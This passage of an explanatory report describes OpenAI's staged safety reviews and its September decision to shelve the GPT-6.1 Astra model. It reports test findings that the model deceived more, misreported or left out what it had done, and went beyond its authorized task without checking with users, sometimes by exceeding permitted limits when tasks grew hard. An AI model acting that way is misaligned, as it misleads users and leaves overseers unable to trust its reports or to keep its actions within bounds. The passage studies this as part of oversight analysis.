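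By November OpenAI was combining different levels of assessment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that before each new stage, from research to internal use to public release, the company reviews whether the safeguards are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. It says the company also monitors its most advanced models in most settings. This is OpenAI's own account of its procedures and does not establish how well they work.

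### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI still made its clearest safety decision of the autumn by judging a whole model. On September 28 it said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor and did not always disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorized task without checking with the user.

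OpenAI could act before a customer's agent caused harm because it had evidence about the same weights customers would have used. Customers could also already use the previous model. Releasing GPT-6.1 Astra and relying on monitors to stop the bad runs would have created much more work and probably some avoidable damage.

The faults also affect whether an inquiry into one run would succeed. It is harder to tell whether an agent's words match its actions if the model often misreports its work. An investigator can compare the agent's report with the logs, but an ordinary user may have only the report. A model's average honesty therefore helps determine how much outside checking each of its runs needs.

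NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* adds that the model had become better at persisting when a task became hard. Persistence is useful for a difficult programming problem, but it's more dangerous when the only way to finish the task is to go outside the permitted limits, as the agents in the July post had done.

OpenAI's verdict applied to one trained version and need not be permanent. The company hopes to train the same base model further and use it for later GPT-6 models. Each will need its own tests, because further training can change how a model behaves.
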